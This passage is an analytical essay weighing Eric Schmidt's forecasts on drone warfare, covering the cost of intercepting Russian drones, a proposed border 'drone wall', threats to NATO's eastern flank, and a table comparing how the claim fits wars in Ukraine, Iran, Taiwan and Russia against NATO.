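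Jets can deal with three drones, but not with the numbers launched in a war. By the estimate Zvenyhorodskyi uses, Russia makes up to 400 long-range drones a day, at $30,000 to $50,000 each. If NATO fired one $400,000 missile at each, it would spend $160 million a day to destroy at most $20 million worth of drones, and would soon run out of missiles. NATO has since announced a plan to invest $40 billion in counter-drone defences over five years. Schmidt is right that NATO needs these defences. A photograph published with Fox News' *Iran's drone swarms challenge US air defenses* shows that a Merops was already in Poland by November 2025, two months after the incursion.

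In his February column, as summarized by Charter 97, Schmidt also forecast that after the war in Ukraine, a "drone wall" of automated drones would watch the country's border with Russia. The drones would carry weapons, because the enemy would try to shoot them down, and would create a hard border several kilometres high and wide. Both countries would keep thousands of ballistic and cruise missiles behind it, and the stalemate would continue.

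The permanent drone wall is one of Schmidt's more plausible forecasts, because it mostly requires the existing kill zone to remain after the fighting ends. The front would still be static and the distances short. But small drones can't stay in the air for long, so the wall would need a steady supply of machines and people to maintain them. Its software would also have to distinguish farmers from raiders for years, in peacetime, when a mistake could restart the war. The wall would not stop ballistic missiles. Schmidt's forecast includes expensive missiles helping to maintain the stalemate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheap drones are the main weapon.

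Drones could also help an attacker. Zvenyhorodskyi warns that after a ceasefire Russia could stockpile thousands of drones, overwhelm the air defences of Poland or a Baltic state and open the way for a ground invasion. NATO's air forces might prevent that, but Bronk fears that Russian air defences could be too strong for them. If neither side won control of the air, the fighting could soon resemble the war in Ukraine.

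### Where the claim fits best and worst

| War | Static land front | Short distances | Air control disputed | Factories near and working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iran, first five weeks | No | No, mostly 100–300 km | No | Near, but heavily bombed |
| Taiwan | Only if a landing stalls | Only near the shore | Probably | Few, and open to attack |
| Russia against NATO | Possibly | Yes | Uncertain | Some, with low output |

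Schmidt's claim applies best to a long land war between neighbours in which both sides can buy drone parts and neither can win control of the air. A renewed war in Ukraine would fit that description, and a war on NATO's eastern border might too if it began badly for NATO's air forces. The claim also applies fairly well to a country defending its coast against invasion, if it stockpiled drones beforehand.

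Ukraine's experience carries over least well to an American war against China fought from distant bases. Drones with enough range would not be cheap, and China would control many of the parts and could make far more drones than the United States. Ukraine's experience also applies poorly to a short campaign by a strong air force, at least for the side with the aircraft. The weaker side may still find cheap drones its best way to make the war expensive, as Iran did.

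The prediction that machines will go into battle before people is harder to apply to other wars than the prediction about drones. Iran used drones to close a strait without clearing any ground for soldiers. The plans for Taiwan use ground robots to help defend a beach, which is easier than taking one. An army sending machines in first across water would have to land them under fire, and the war in Ukraine offers almost no guidance on how to do that.
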